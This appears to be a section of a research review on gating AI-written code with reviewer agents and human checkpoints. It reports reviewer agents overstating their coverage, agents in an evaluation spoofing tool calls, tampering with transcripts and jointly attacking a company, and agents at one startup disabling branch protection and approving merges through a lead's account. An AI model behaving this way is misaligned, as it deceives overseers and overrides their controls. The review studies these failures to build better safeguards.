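A reviewer can divide a large set of files among subagents, separate agents that each take part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models. They prohibited subagents in 600 runs and required them in another 600, with the tasks otherwise unchanged.

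| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews in total | 276 | 183 |
| Incomplete reviews that disclosed the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Delegating to subagents improved the reviews, which covered more files, found more defects and misled the reader less often overall. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the reviewer hardly ever disclosed this in the brief.

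The main agent may not know what its subagents skipped. It usually works from their summaries, and Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If the main agent doesn't know about the gaps, an instruction to report them honestly would not help much, because it would first need an accurate record of what each subagent had read.

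### Checking a reviewer's coverage

The obvious remedy is for the orchestrator to work out the reviewer's coverage from its tool log, as OverclaimBench does. For a change to the payment service, this could work as follows:

1. The orchestrator lists the files that the review must cover, including unchanged files that the acceptance criteria mention.
2. The reviewer returns its findings and reports that it has examined all 14 files.
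3. A program compares the list with the text that the tools returned to the reviewer and its subagents. It finds nothing from the file that stores payment keys.
4. The orchestrator sends that file back for review. Until the reviewer has read it, the gate records coverage of 13 out of 14 files and treats "no defect found" as applying only to those 13.

The program should count lines as well as files, because agents read less than half of the lines in 17.8 percent of the OverclaimBench runs that covered every file. Agents reported 83.2 percent of the defects when the lines they read contained all the necessary evidence, and only 1.8 percent otherwise.

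Full coverage still doesn't prove that the reviewer checked what it read. In follow-up tests on the proof task, Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file with the defect. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, without noting the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, although only the faulty step lacked one. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and filled in the version it expected. A model reviewing payment code might similarly describe the usual way to handle retries instead of what the code does. Requiring exact quotations from the file would make such substitutions easier to spot.

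A reviewer looking for one kind of security flaw can reasonably search for the relevant functions instead of reading every line, as long as its report describes the search. The gate should also avoid punishing disclosure, which happens if a reviewer that admits skipping two files has to start again, while one that skips them without saying so has its approval accepted. Yang and colleagues warn of a similar problem in scoring reports. If evaluators penalise only false claims, an agent can score well by saying very little, so evaluators should also give credit for accurate claims about work the agent did.

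### Reviewers swayed by the author's account

An author agent's explanation can influence a reviewer even when the reviewer can read the code. In the previous section, for example, every model approved a faulty condition that was described as correct in both a comment and the pull request's description.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several experiments on this effect in security reviews. In one, researchers added information such as the name of the code's author or a note that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe. This influenced all eight models, mainly by changing how likely they were to report any problem. It had less effect on how well they told faulty code from sound code. A reassuring note can therefore lower both recall and the number of false alarms, so a team that tracks only false alarms might mistake the change for an improvement.

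The evidence is mixed on whether misleading comments and descriptions deceive reviewers. One experiment found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models, though with 100 samples it could easily have missed a modest effect. Another study found that misleading pull-request descriptions could hide real flaws from deployed reviewers. A third found that removing unverifiable comments protected reviewers better than instructing them to distrust the comments. A pipeline could therefore give the reviewer only the specification and the code without comments at first, then compare the author's explanation with the code in a later check.

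Confident wording may also sway reviewers. Yang and colleagues cite research in which language-model judges relied on confident closing statements, and another case in which a model learned to add assurances of success that raised its scores without making its answers more accurate. But in an older test, fixed persuasive answers that contained nothing about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons. Confident wording is probably most dangerous when the work is plausible and the evidence is incomplete, as in many of the false reports from SWE-chat.

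### Leniency toward a model's own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a model reviews its own work leniently depends mainly on whether the review takes place in the conversation that produced the work or in a fresh context. The study compared the two settings by having ten models, up to GPT-5, judge code changes and other actions.

When models judged repairs to real software in a fresh context, their scores separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen broken one. It fell to 0.92 when the model judged its patch in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and judged the patch in a single response. In those two settings, the models gave higher scores mainly to broken patches, which are the ones a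 gate needs to stop.

Telling a reviewer in a fresh context that the same model had written the code did not by itself make it lenient. Letting the model reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias. These results support using a fresh context, but they give no reason to forbid a reviewer that uses the same model as the author. Such a reviewer may still miss the same defects as the author, as the section on independence explains.

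A team can easily overlook this bias when testing its reviewer. The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced, and weak or absent when the model judged examples from other models or people. A reviewer that scores well on a fixed set of examples may therefore do worse when it checks its own recent work in a pipeline.

#### Malicious changes

In one part of their study, Khullar and colleagues planted instructions in software projects that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve those patches. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve a patch when it was in their own conversation than when it was presented in a fresh context. The models wrote these patches because of the planted instructions, so the experiment did not test an agent with its own plan to cause harm.

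Recall on accidental defects probably overstates recall on malicious ones. The security flaws in *SecPRBench*, for example, came from developers who weren't trying to hide them, and an author who wanted a flaw to survive review would presumably make it harder to notice. A team could measure recall on malicious defects by having trusted people plant realistic malicious changes and recording which ones its reviewers stop.

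### When the record itself is false

A detector that compares reports with records depends on the records being true. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym tampered with some of their records. The evaluation required them to exploit known software flaws, but some tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

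METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. At least 96, or roughly 7 percent, contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls, where the transcript showed something different from what the agent had run. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

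This is the clearest case of intent to deceive in the evidence reviewed here. The agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted an automated scorer to judge that they had solved the tasks legitimately. In the cases METR saw, they never said they aimed to fool people. The spoofed calls METR found were small tests, and it saw no agent use them to get a false solution accepted. The scorer did not check transcripts in the way the agents expected.

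The figure of 96 is a minimum because METR searched the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed several known cases. Some transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and more sophisticated tampering might have been harder to find. The 7 percent applies to agents that joined the unauthorised message board during one unusual incident, so it can't be generalised to all coding agents.

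The incident is a strong reason for a gated pipeline to keep records on systems that the author agent can't reach and to compare records from different sources. For example, when the payment service runs its crash test, CI's log can show one charge, and a simulated card company on a separate system can keep its own list. An agent that altered the log would also have to alter the list to keep the two consistent.

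Reading the records can also be expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access over six days of investigation, and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. A developer can afford this after a serious incident, but routine changes need much cheaper checks on a few important claims.

### Agents that deceive deliberately

Nobody knows how well reviewers would catch a capable author agent that was trying to deceive them. The detector's 87 percent recall was measured on reports from ordinary coding work, where agents had no evident reason to study the detector. Yang and colleagues warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector may teach the agent to evade it. Recall could then fall sharply, and the team would see fewer flagged reports without knowing whether the agents had become more honest.

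Counts of past cases have a similar problem. Tang and colleagues could include a false report only if a developer objected to it, and Yang and colleagues only if the record showed a problem. If the developer missed a deception and the record showed no sign of it, neither study would include it. The true rate of deliberate deception in everyday coding could be close to zero or higher than anyone has noticed.

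METR could establish the agents' purpose because it could read their unedited reasoning. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not see that reasoning, and METR isn't sure why. If future agents expect reviewers to read their reasoning, they may reveal less in it, and a pipeline that relies on it to detect deception could lose that evidence.

It is also unclear whether reviewer agents would side with the agents they review. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some volunteered, and others were recruited, sometimes under significant pressure from fellow agents. Those agents shared a goal, whereas a reviewer and an author in a well-designed pipeline should not. But none of the experiments described here tested whether a reviewer would knowingly approve a bad change to help its author. Using different models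 for the two roles would not rule this out.

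## What do human checkpoints add?

Reviewer agents now find many of the bugs that people miss, so catching more bugs is a weak reason to add a human checkpoint. The stronger reasons involve decisions that an agent has no authority to make.

At a human checkpoint, a reviewer can check whether the specification describes what somebody wanted. For example, an agent may correctly guess whether a train ticket shop wants to let a customer buy two identical tickets, but a person still has to confirm the guess.

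A person can also accept a stated risk. Suppose the assurance report lists simultaneous requests to different copies of the service as "not verified". The company may release the new version anyway because the case is rare and delay is expensive. Somebody with the authority to risk the company's money and its customers' trust should make that choice, because reading more of the code would not settle it.

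Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result, and engineers disagree about who. In a survey described in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), LeadDev asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent chose the person who requested the change, and 14 percent chose the person who approved it. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey.

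In the handbook *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that only people with control over an outcome should be held responsible for it. Control requires the authority to stop the action, access to the evidence, the tools to intervene and enough time to use them. By that test, an engineer on duty who could only watch double charges happen should not be blamed for them.

### Where to place the checkpoint

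A person can approve the plan, each action an agent takes, the merge or the release, or inspect a sample of finished work.

| Checkpoint | What the person can still change | What the person can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The whole approach, before any code exists | Mistakes the coding agent makes later |
| Single action, such as a command | That action, before it takes effect | Harm that builds up over several harmless-looking actions |
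| Merge | The exact code | Faults buried in a large change |
| Release | Whether and when customers get the new version | Details of the many changes it contains |
| Sample afterwards | The rules for future work | Defects outside the sample |

Jarmak's rule is to put the checkpoint where a person can still change the outcome. If agents tend to expand the scope of a task without asking, reviewing the plan can catch this before they do work that would have to be thrown away at the merge. If deployment is the irreversible step, approval has to come before it, because a later approval only documents what happened.

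Many agent products ask a person to approve individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists 15 production systems that pause for this approval. These pauses can prevent immediate damage, but they interrupt people constantly, so teams want to know when they can stop asking. Jarmak recommends deciding this separately for each class of action, since hundreds of successful service restarts are not evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords.

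The approval rate alone is also a poor guide. If a person corrects the target database before approving each command, the approval rate is 100 percent, but an agent working alone would repeat the same error each time. Jarmak therefore also records corrections and later outcomes, and always requires human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects. No measurements support one practitioner's suggested threshold of about 95 percent unmodified approvals.

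Sampling takes the least effort per change, but it can't stop a defect. A small sample with no defects is also weak evidence that rare defects are absent, as with the 100 pairs of test requests. The sample needs to include changes that the automated checks didn't flag, because a team that inspects only flagged changes never learns what its checks miss.

### Approving one step of a longer task

The main weakness of action-by-action approval is that a harmless-looking step can complete something the user prohibited. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

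Researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
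| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the relevant steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information, and the benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

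In a test where half the requests were unsafe, people let through almost a quarter of the unsafe ones even with the best screen. Such requests are rare in ordinary work, so people would probably be less alert. In a separate test without human participants, the monitoring program behind the last screen detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When the program could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. It is therefore better to have a program enforce a rule as definite as "summary totals only" and a person decide the cases where the program lacks evidence.

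### "Who Approved This?"

A merge approval covers the whole change, but its record may not reflect a person's decision. The startup mentioned earlier, where agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, is Bashi AI, a London company that builds credit-analysis software. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the technical lead, studied the 786 pull requests merged into the company's product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Markers or other signs linked 657 of them to agents.

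The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how it protects its clients' data. It planned to show the auditor that somebody other than the author had approved every change. From 3 October, GitHub, which hosts the code, accepted a merge into the main branch only if an account other than the author's had approved the exact version being merged and that version had passed a required test.

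Excluding automatic updates of outside libraries, all 263 merges into the main branch over the next two weeks met the rule. For 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only valid approval was one that a Claude Code session had submitted from Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried a marker showing that another agent had helped build it, yet GitHub showed one person checking another's work.

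Manji had set up a session to review the engineers' pull requests and approve them through the lead account, so no agent had broken in. The session passed on Manji's decision in some of these approvals and made the decision itself in others, but nobody recorded which were which.

#### What the records could show

Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agent sessions, which covered the period from 14 September.

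| Question about an approval from the lead account | GitHub's records | Session transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Which account approved which version, and when? | Yes | Partly |
| Did an agent submit the approval? | No | Yes |
| Did a person read the change? | No | No |
| Who decided to accept it? | No | No |

The 71 merges therefore aren't all cases in which no person decided. The other 192 rested on approvals from the two engineers' accounts, but a person didn't necessarily read them. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer reported checking the findings and deciding what to post after review agents had read the changes, run the tests and drafted the reviews. The number of merges that no person examined could be lower or higher than 71.

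The same engineer approved two pull requests on 16 October "with one precondition". GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged before anyone had met the precondition. A reviewer who wants something fixed first has to request changes instead of approving.

#### Where enforcement did not reach

Manji recalculated from GitHub's records whether each merge had the required approval and test. The rule had held wherever it was switched on, and the exceptions had three causes:

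- **Agents switched the rule off.** On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, under a recorded emergency change, scripts suspended enforcement around individual merges. The lead account could change the rule as well as approve under it, so the agents could too.
- **A script misread the tests.** On 1 October, while enforcement was off, the merging script read a summary status instead of the required test. It recorded four merges as passing. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.
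- **The branches had no protection.** On 14 October an agent merged seven linked pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds. Six of the approvals were for versions that had since changed, and the tests on the new versions had not started.

The last case did not break the company's rule, which covered only the main and production branches. The six tests later passed, and the combined change of 1,325 lines needed a new approval and test before it reached the main branch. But GitHub's history lists all seven merges under Manji's name, and an auditor would have no reason to doubt this.

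Written instructions had not prevented such actions either. In August, a session told to research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of 45 standing corrections the team later wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as text.

#### The proposed remedies

Manji would give each agent role its own GitHub identity and require approval from a code owner, listing only people as code owners. Agents could still comment, but their approvals would not satisfy the rule. Only people could change the protection settings. The decision would also need a record that no agent can write.

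Other proposals are to require someone who didn't make the latest update to approve it, to log every change to the protection settings, and to rerun the recalculation on a schedule. Most of these proposals are untested. Three days after the study period ended, the agents were still using Manji's account.

The study covers one small company, and Manji directed the agents, managed both engineers who answered questions, and used Claude to help analyse the data. The 27 percent figure can't be applied to other teams. But the underlying weakness can arise wherever agents act through people's accounts, and a team that looked only at its GitHub history would not notice it.

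### Approvals that do not control what happens

At Bashi AI the uncertainty was about who had approved. Even when a person clearly did, the action that follows may differ from the one they had in mind. Yang Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, sorts these mismatches into six kinds:

| Kind | How the approval and the action come apart |
|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command also reads a file that the approver had no reason to expect |
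| Argument | An approved command sets off a project script that does more than the command describes |
| Temporal | An agent uses an approval from an earlier session |
| Tool | A different tool or program from the one approved does the work |
| Delegation | A subagent uses an approval given to the main agent |
| Semantic | The description shown to the person leaves out part of the action |

None of these requires a malicious agent. In one of Wang's tests, a person approved a command to save a set of code changes, and in 9 of 20 runs one of the project's own scripts then added another file to the set. Wang built the test projects to contain such openings and tested only Claude Code, so the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is.

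Wang also built a token that ties an approval to one agent, session, tool and set of arguments. It stopped subagents from using the main agent's approval, and it rejected a simulated approval from an earlier session. It had no effect on scope mismatches and almost none on argument mismatches, where the command usually matched the approved one and only its effects differed. Catching those requires limits on what the running command can read or change.

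*Guarded Commits* (2026) ties an approval to the evidence the person reviewed, the version of the policy in force and the path the work took. GitHub's protection ties an approval to the state of the code, but not to the evidence. If somebody approved the payment change after seeing a report that was later replaced, GitHub would not preserve the version they saw.

A gate can also fail more simply, if it records a person's decision but doesn't enforce it. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that agents were not allowed to make. An audit found that some scripts continued when a required component was missing, so an action could bypass the person. Jarmak concludes that a gate that can't change execution only records assent.

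To test for this, Jarmak applies four conditions from an academic framework. The person must be able to stop or change the action, see the relevant evidence beforehand, decide without a forced default or an impossible workload, and understand and intend to do the job. Nobody has validated these conditions as a universal test, but a team can check the first one directly. For the payment service, a reviewer could reject a harmless trial change in an isolated copy of the pipeline and confirm that the merging program does not merge it. The team could then disconnect the approval service and confirm that nothing merges.

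### Do reviewers keep paying attention?

Even a working checkpoint depends on the person reviewing what reaches it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub in 2025. It compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half, 11,429 reviews in all. The share that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent.

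Human reviewers left an average of 22 percent fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second, probably because pull requests spent longer in the queue. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient toward all pull requests.

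Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, they may have approved more under work pressure, or they may have stopped looking closely. They favour the last, partly because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality, so it can't separate growing carelessness from justified trust.

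Later data also suggest that people are giving each line less attention. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines in the projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI and to 46 percent for those that didn't. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without AI, so counting reviews would not have revealed the decline.

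*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) provides some counter-evidence from one company, where AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge. This is compatible with an overall decline in review attention, because reviewers can look slightly harder at AI-written changes than at others while giving every change less attention than before.

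In the LeadDev survey, 82 percent said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. But 58 percent said they understand the intent rather than every detail, and 11 percent mostly check that the code runs and passes tests. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Forty-five percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and the survey's sponsor sells a product to relieve that bottleneck. These are respondents' opinions, and only 22 percent said their organisations track defects that reach production.

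#### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these faults were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the faults. For the payment service, a generic check would be making one ordinary payment and seeing it succeed. Some participants saw evidence of a fault but misread it.

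Help from a reviewer agent doesn't necessarily correct this. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew the developers' attention to different parts of the code. The developers found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save time.

Telling reviewers that code is AI-generated has mixed effects. Jarmak cites a laboratory study of 28 developers who searched and checked more, and repaired code better, when they knew that a machine had generated it. But in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code under different labels, and their ratings were biased by the author's stated seniority but not by a note that the author had used AI. The effect of seniority matters when agents use people's accounts. At Bashi AI, agents opened most pull requests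 under the technical lead's name, so reviewers may have judged an agent's work as if it came from the most senior engineer.

Asking people to be more careful is unlikely to help much. Jarmak describes five experiments in which people checked an AI's answers more when checking took less effort or mistakes mattered more. In another experiment, with 199 participants, people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when the screen forced them to think first, for example by having them answer before seeing its suggestion. They liked the most effective versions of the screen least. None of these experiments involved reviewing large code changes.

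### Fewer decisions, better placed

Human review may become a formality because agents can multiply the number of changes without giving reviewers more time to read them. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco in which people found far fewer defects once they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, the 1,325 lines in Bashi AI's eight linked pull requests would take more than two and a half hours to read. One engineer submitted approvals for all eight within ten minutes, though the engineer may have read the code earlier and agents probably drafted the reviews.

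On this view, approval from someone who couldn't have read the change is worse than no approval, because it makes the change look checked and shifts the blame to the person who signed. Manji cites one researcher, Monperrus, who argues that inspection by agents will replace human code review altogether.

The reply is that the arithmetic is right, so people should make fewer decisions and have time for each. Buenahora, whose employer Cortex sells tools for managing software quality, would let agents and tests handle formatting, renames and similar low-risk changes. People would concentrate on security, customer data, database structure and anything hard to reverse. The software company Tealium labels pull requests that exceed 1,000 lines, touch a file without tests or alter the database structure. Anthropic also sorts changes by risk. Cortex still has a person approve every pull request, but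 its review agent recommends how much effort each one needs.

Some evidence favours having people review only the cases that a monitor flags. Jarmak cites an experiment in which this detected about 15 percent more misbehaviour by agents than spreading human review over every case, with false alarms held at 1 percent. The agents were misbehaving covertly in a test environment, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary code review. No study described here compares the two policies on real pull requests and counts the defects that reach customers.

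The reply also depends on sorting changes correctly. A one-line edit to the payment key could look low-risk to an agent and still charge customers twice. In the LeadDev survey, 68 percent said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. For both systems to reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A team therefore can't use accuracy alone to work out how much human review a system needs.

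People who see only rare, difficult cases may also become less familiar with how the system normally behaves. Jarmak takes this concern from research on industrial control rooms in the 1980s, and nobody has measured it for code review. Inspecting a random sample of routine changes would keep reviewers familiar with the code and show how often the sorting goes wrong.

The reply is the more convincing of the two positions on decisions about purpose and risk, but the less convincing on line-by-line reading. The person at a payment checkpoint should get a specific question to decide, with the evidence beside it, such as "May we release this version although nobody has tested simultaneous requests to different copies?" A box marked "I have reviewed this change" is easy to click without reviewing anything. The specific question takes a few minutes to answer, and the answer records which risk the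 person accepted.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring for individuals and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely.

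Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs the finished system in use and doesn't require a person to approve each pull request. A pipeline that writes code for an online shop would normally fall outside it. If the same pipeline builds a system that decides who gets a loan, that system needs the controls the article describes, and the pipeline's specification should include them as acceptance criteria.

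The Act originally set these duties to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Developers of such systems will need to check which date now applies.

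## How do companies combine these checks, and what have they measured?

Anthropic's Claude Code team sends only some of its merge decisions to people. According to Wang and two colleagues on the team, the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without a rise in incidents or reverts (merged changes that the team has to undo). The team tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets and how long it waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because fixing problems after a merge can use up the time saved on review.

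### A change in the Claude Code pipeline

If the payment change went through this pipeline, Claude would run the tests, the build and a linter, which flags suspicious or badly formed code, before anyone opened a pull request. The team would ask Claude to show the result of a check it can run, such as a test or a screenshot to compare with the design. A second agent would then read the change in a fresh context. Most changes go through at least one round of review and repair before a person looks at them.

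Once the pull request is open, required CI tests the code on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge. Several agents also review the code for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and only those that pass the vote are kept and ranked by severity. There is a separate security review, and open findings from either review block the merge.

The team's gate is therefore stricter than Anthropic's commercial product, whose findings are only advisory. According to Anthropic's documentation, if one of the product's reviews crashes or times out, it doesn't block the merge or restart on its own. A team that builds its own gate on the findings needs to treat a missing result as indeterminate, or a reviewer outage would let code merge without the review.

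A classifier then reads the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, lists billing, the auto-updater and the CI files. The payment change would therefore go to a person even if the classifier mistook it for a harmless edit. Reviewing the other two protects the pipeline itself, because an agent that could edit CI files unseen could weaken the tests, and a broken updater could keep users from receiving the fix. An agent's approval never counts as a person's, whereas Bashi AI could not tell the two apart in GitHub's records.

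After approval, a merge queue reruns the checks on the latest shared code with the change applied, so the team doesn't rely on stale results. The new version goes first to Anthropic's employees, behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. It then goes to outside users on the "latest" channel, and later to those on the "stable" channel. The author and the engineer on duty watch for problems and can turn off the flag, merge a fix or revert the change.

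After a pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, the team added a rule that the reviewer stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ mentions a related problem, in which a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A fresh review of a large codebase can nearly always find something, so without a cap the loop may never end.

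### Fewer reverts per merge

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. The number of reverts may still have grown. For example, a team that reverted 5 percent of 1,000 pull requests and later 3 percent of 2,000 would go from 50 reverts to 60.

The team evidently merged twice as much without reverting a larger share. Without a comparison group, the figures can't show that the review process caused the improvement. Newer models may have written better code over the same four months. Agents may also have opened more small, safe pull requests, which would lower the average revert rate without making changes to payment code any safer. Willison, who interviewed members of the team in July, reports that people still reviewed critical changes by hand, while the "outer layers" of the product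 relied increasingly on automated review. The revert rate covers both kinds of change and probably reflects the outer layers more.

Reverts also undercount defects. A team can deal with a faulty feature by turning off its flag, which hides it from users but leaves the code merged, or by merging a repair, which counts as another successful change. A team that gets better at either will revert less with the same number of bugs. The count also ignores severity, so a revert for a misspelt label counts as much as one for a double charge. It also leaves out faults that nobody notices. For example, the service that mistook two train tickets for one would have passed its tests and stayed in production until customers complained. The incident rate would include some of these cases, but the published improvement is in merges and reverts.

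### Does the pipeline need a second model?

paddo's main objection to the process is that every reviewer is Claude, including the agents that vote on findings, so five Claude agents share any blind spot Claude has. paddo has a second model, such as Codex, Grok or Gemini, review changes that Claude has already reviewed. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, paddo counted 51 of these second reviews. Of those, 45 found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. In one case, Codex and Grok both found that the code counted a refund twice after a request to the payment company Stripe timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

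paddo calls these numbers rough. A single pull request supplied 12 of the 29 serious results, the Claude reviews ran at medium effort, and some of the bugs arrived in commits made after Claude's review. The larger problem is that paddo didn't run Claude a second time on the same changes. A second Claude review would have found some of those bugs too, and Song's experiment suggests that part of any gain comes from adding a better reviewer, whatever company made it. The log is a good reason for the Claude Code team to try another model on its own past bugs, and weak evidence of how much it would gain.

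According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise the score. The team could use the same test cases to try a reviewer from another company.

### Anthropic's security figures

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes the company's review process in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Claude writes about 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges. Several reviewer agents check each pull request, each with a narrow task and access to records of past incidents. People review regulated or critical code, and some codebases require human approval for every change.

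Two agents that run on the same model can misunderstand the same code in the same way, even if they have different tasks. Clinton's argument that several narrow reviewers don't share biases and blind spots is therefore too strong when they all run on one model.

The share of pull requests that get substantive review comments has grown from 16 to 54 percent. Clinton credits a rule that reviewer agents must write a proof that each finding is valid. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported the same two figures in March as the rates before and after the company introduced its multi-agent reviewer, so they predate the steep growth in changes between May and September. The figures also measure how often reviewers comment, whether or not the comments are correct, so a reviewer that raised many false alarms would score well too.

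According to Anthropic's March announcement, the reviewer found something in 84 percent of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31 percent of changes shorter than 50 lines. It flagged a one-line change that would have broken a production service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. That is far below the false alarm rates in the benchmarks described earlier, most likely because engineers often just ignore comments they disagree with.

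A review costs customers $15 to $25 on average. Anthropic merged about 30,000 changes on its busiest day in September, and reviewing each one once at that price would cost $450,000 to $750,000. Clinton expects the cost of each review to fall while the total cost keeps growing with the amount of code.

Anthropic also judged that its present automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. These bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so they are a harder test than average bugs, and catching a third of them is a real gain. The figure could be lower for new bugs, because the automated reviewers can use records of past incidents and Clinton doesn't explain whether the test withheld those records. A report on an outage should make its cause easy to find, so a fairer test would use only incidents that happened after the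 reviewers' records end.

Security review of designs has become less important at Anthropic. The security team used to examine a project's design before anyone wrote code, because finding a mistake then could save months of work. Claude now does the first assessment, and a team can approve its own project if Claude rates the risk as low. Clinton thinks detailed design review is less critical now that agents can build several prototypes of a feature in hours. That fits the weak evidence for the old claims that late fixes cost many times more than early ones, though a quick prototype won't reveal a misunderstanding shared by the people trying it.

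### Shadow mode and sampled approvals

A new reviewer agent at Anthropic starts in shadow mode, where a person has to approve its comments. It gains authority as the security team comes to trust it. The team also inserts malicious changes to see whether the reviewer notices them, but Clinton gives no results.

Once a reviewer can approve changes, the system logs each approval with the reasons for it, and people read a sample weighted towards risky changes. Even if they found no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen approvals, the error rate could still be nearly 1 percent, by the same arithmetic as for the 100 pairs of test requests. If the system approved 10,000 changes a day, that would mean almost 100 bad merges daily. Weighting the sample by risk makes it more likely to include dangerous changes, but the sample's error rate then doesn't apply to approvals as a whole unless somebody corrects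 for the weights.

### The agent that asked another agent for a fix

When an alert goes off at Anthropic, an incident-response agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause and writes a report. Sometimes it also writes the code for a fix, but it can't release the fix because its account can only read production logs, write new documents and post in company channels.

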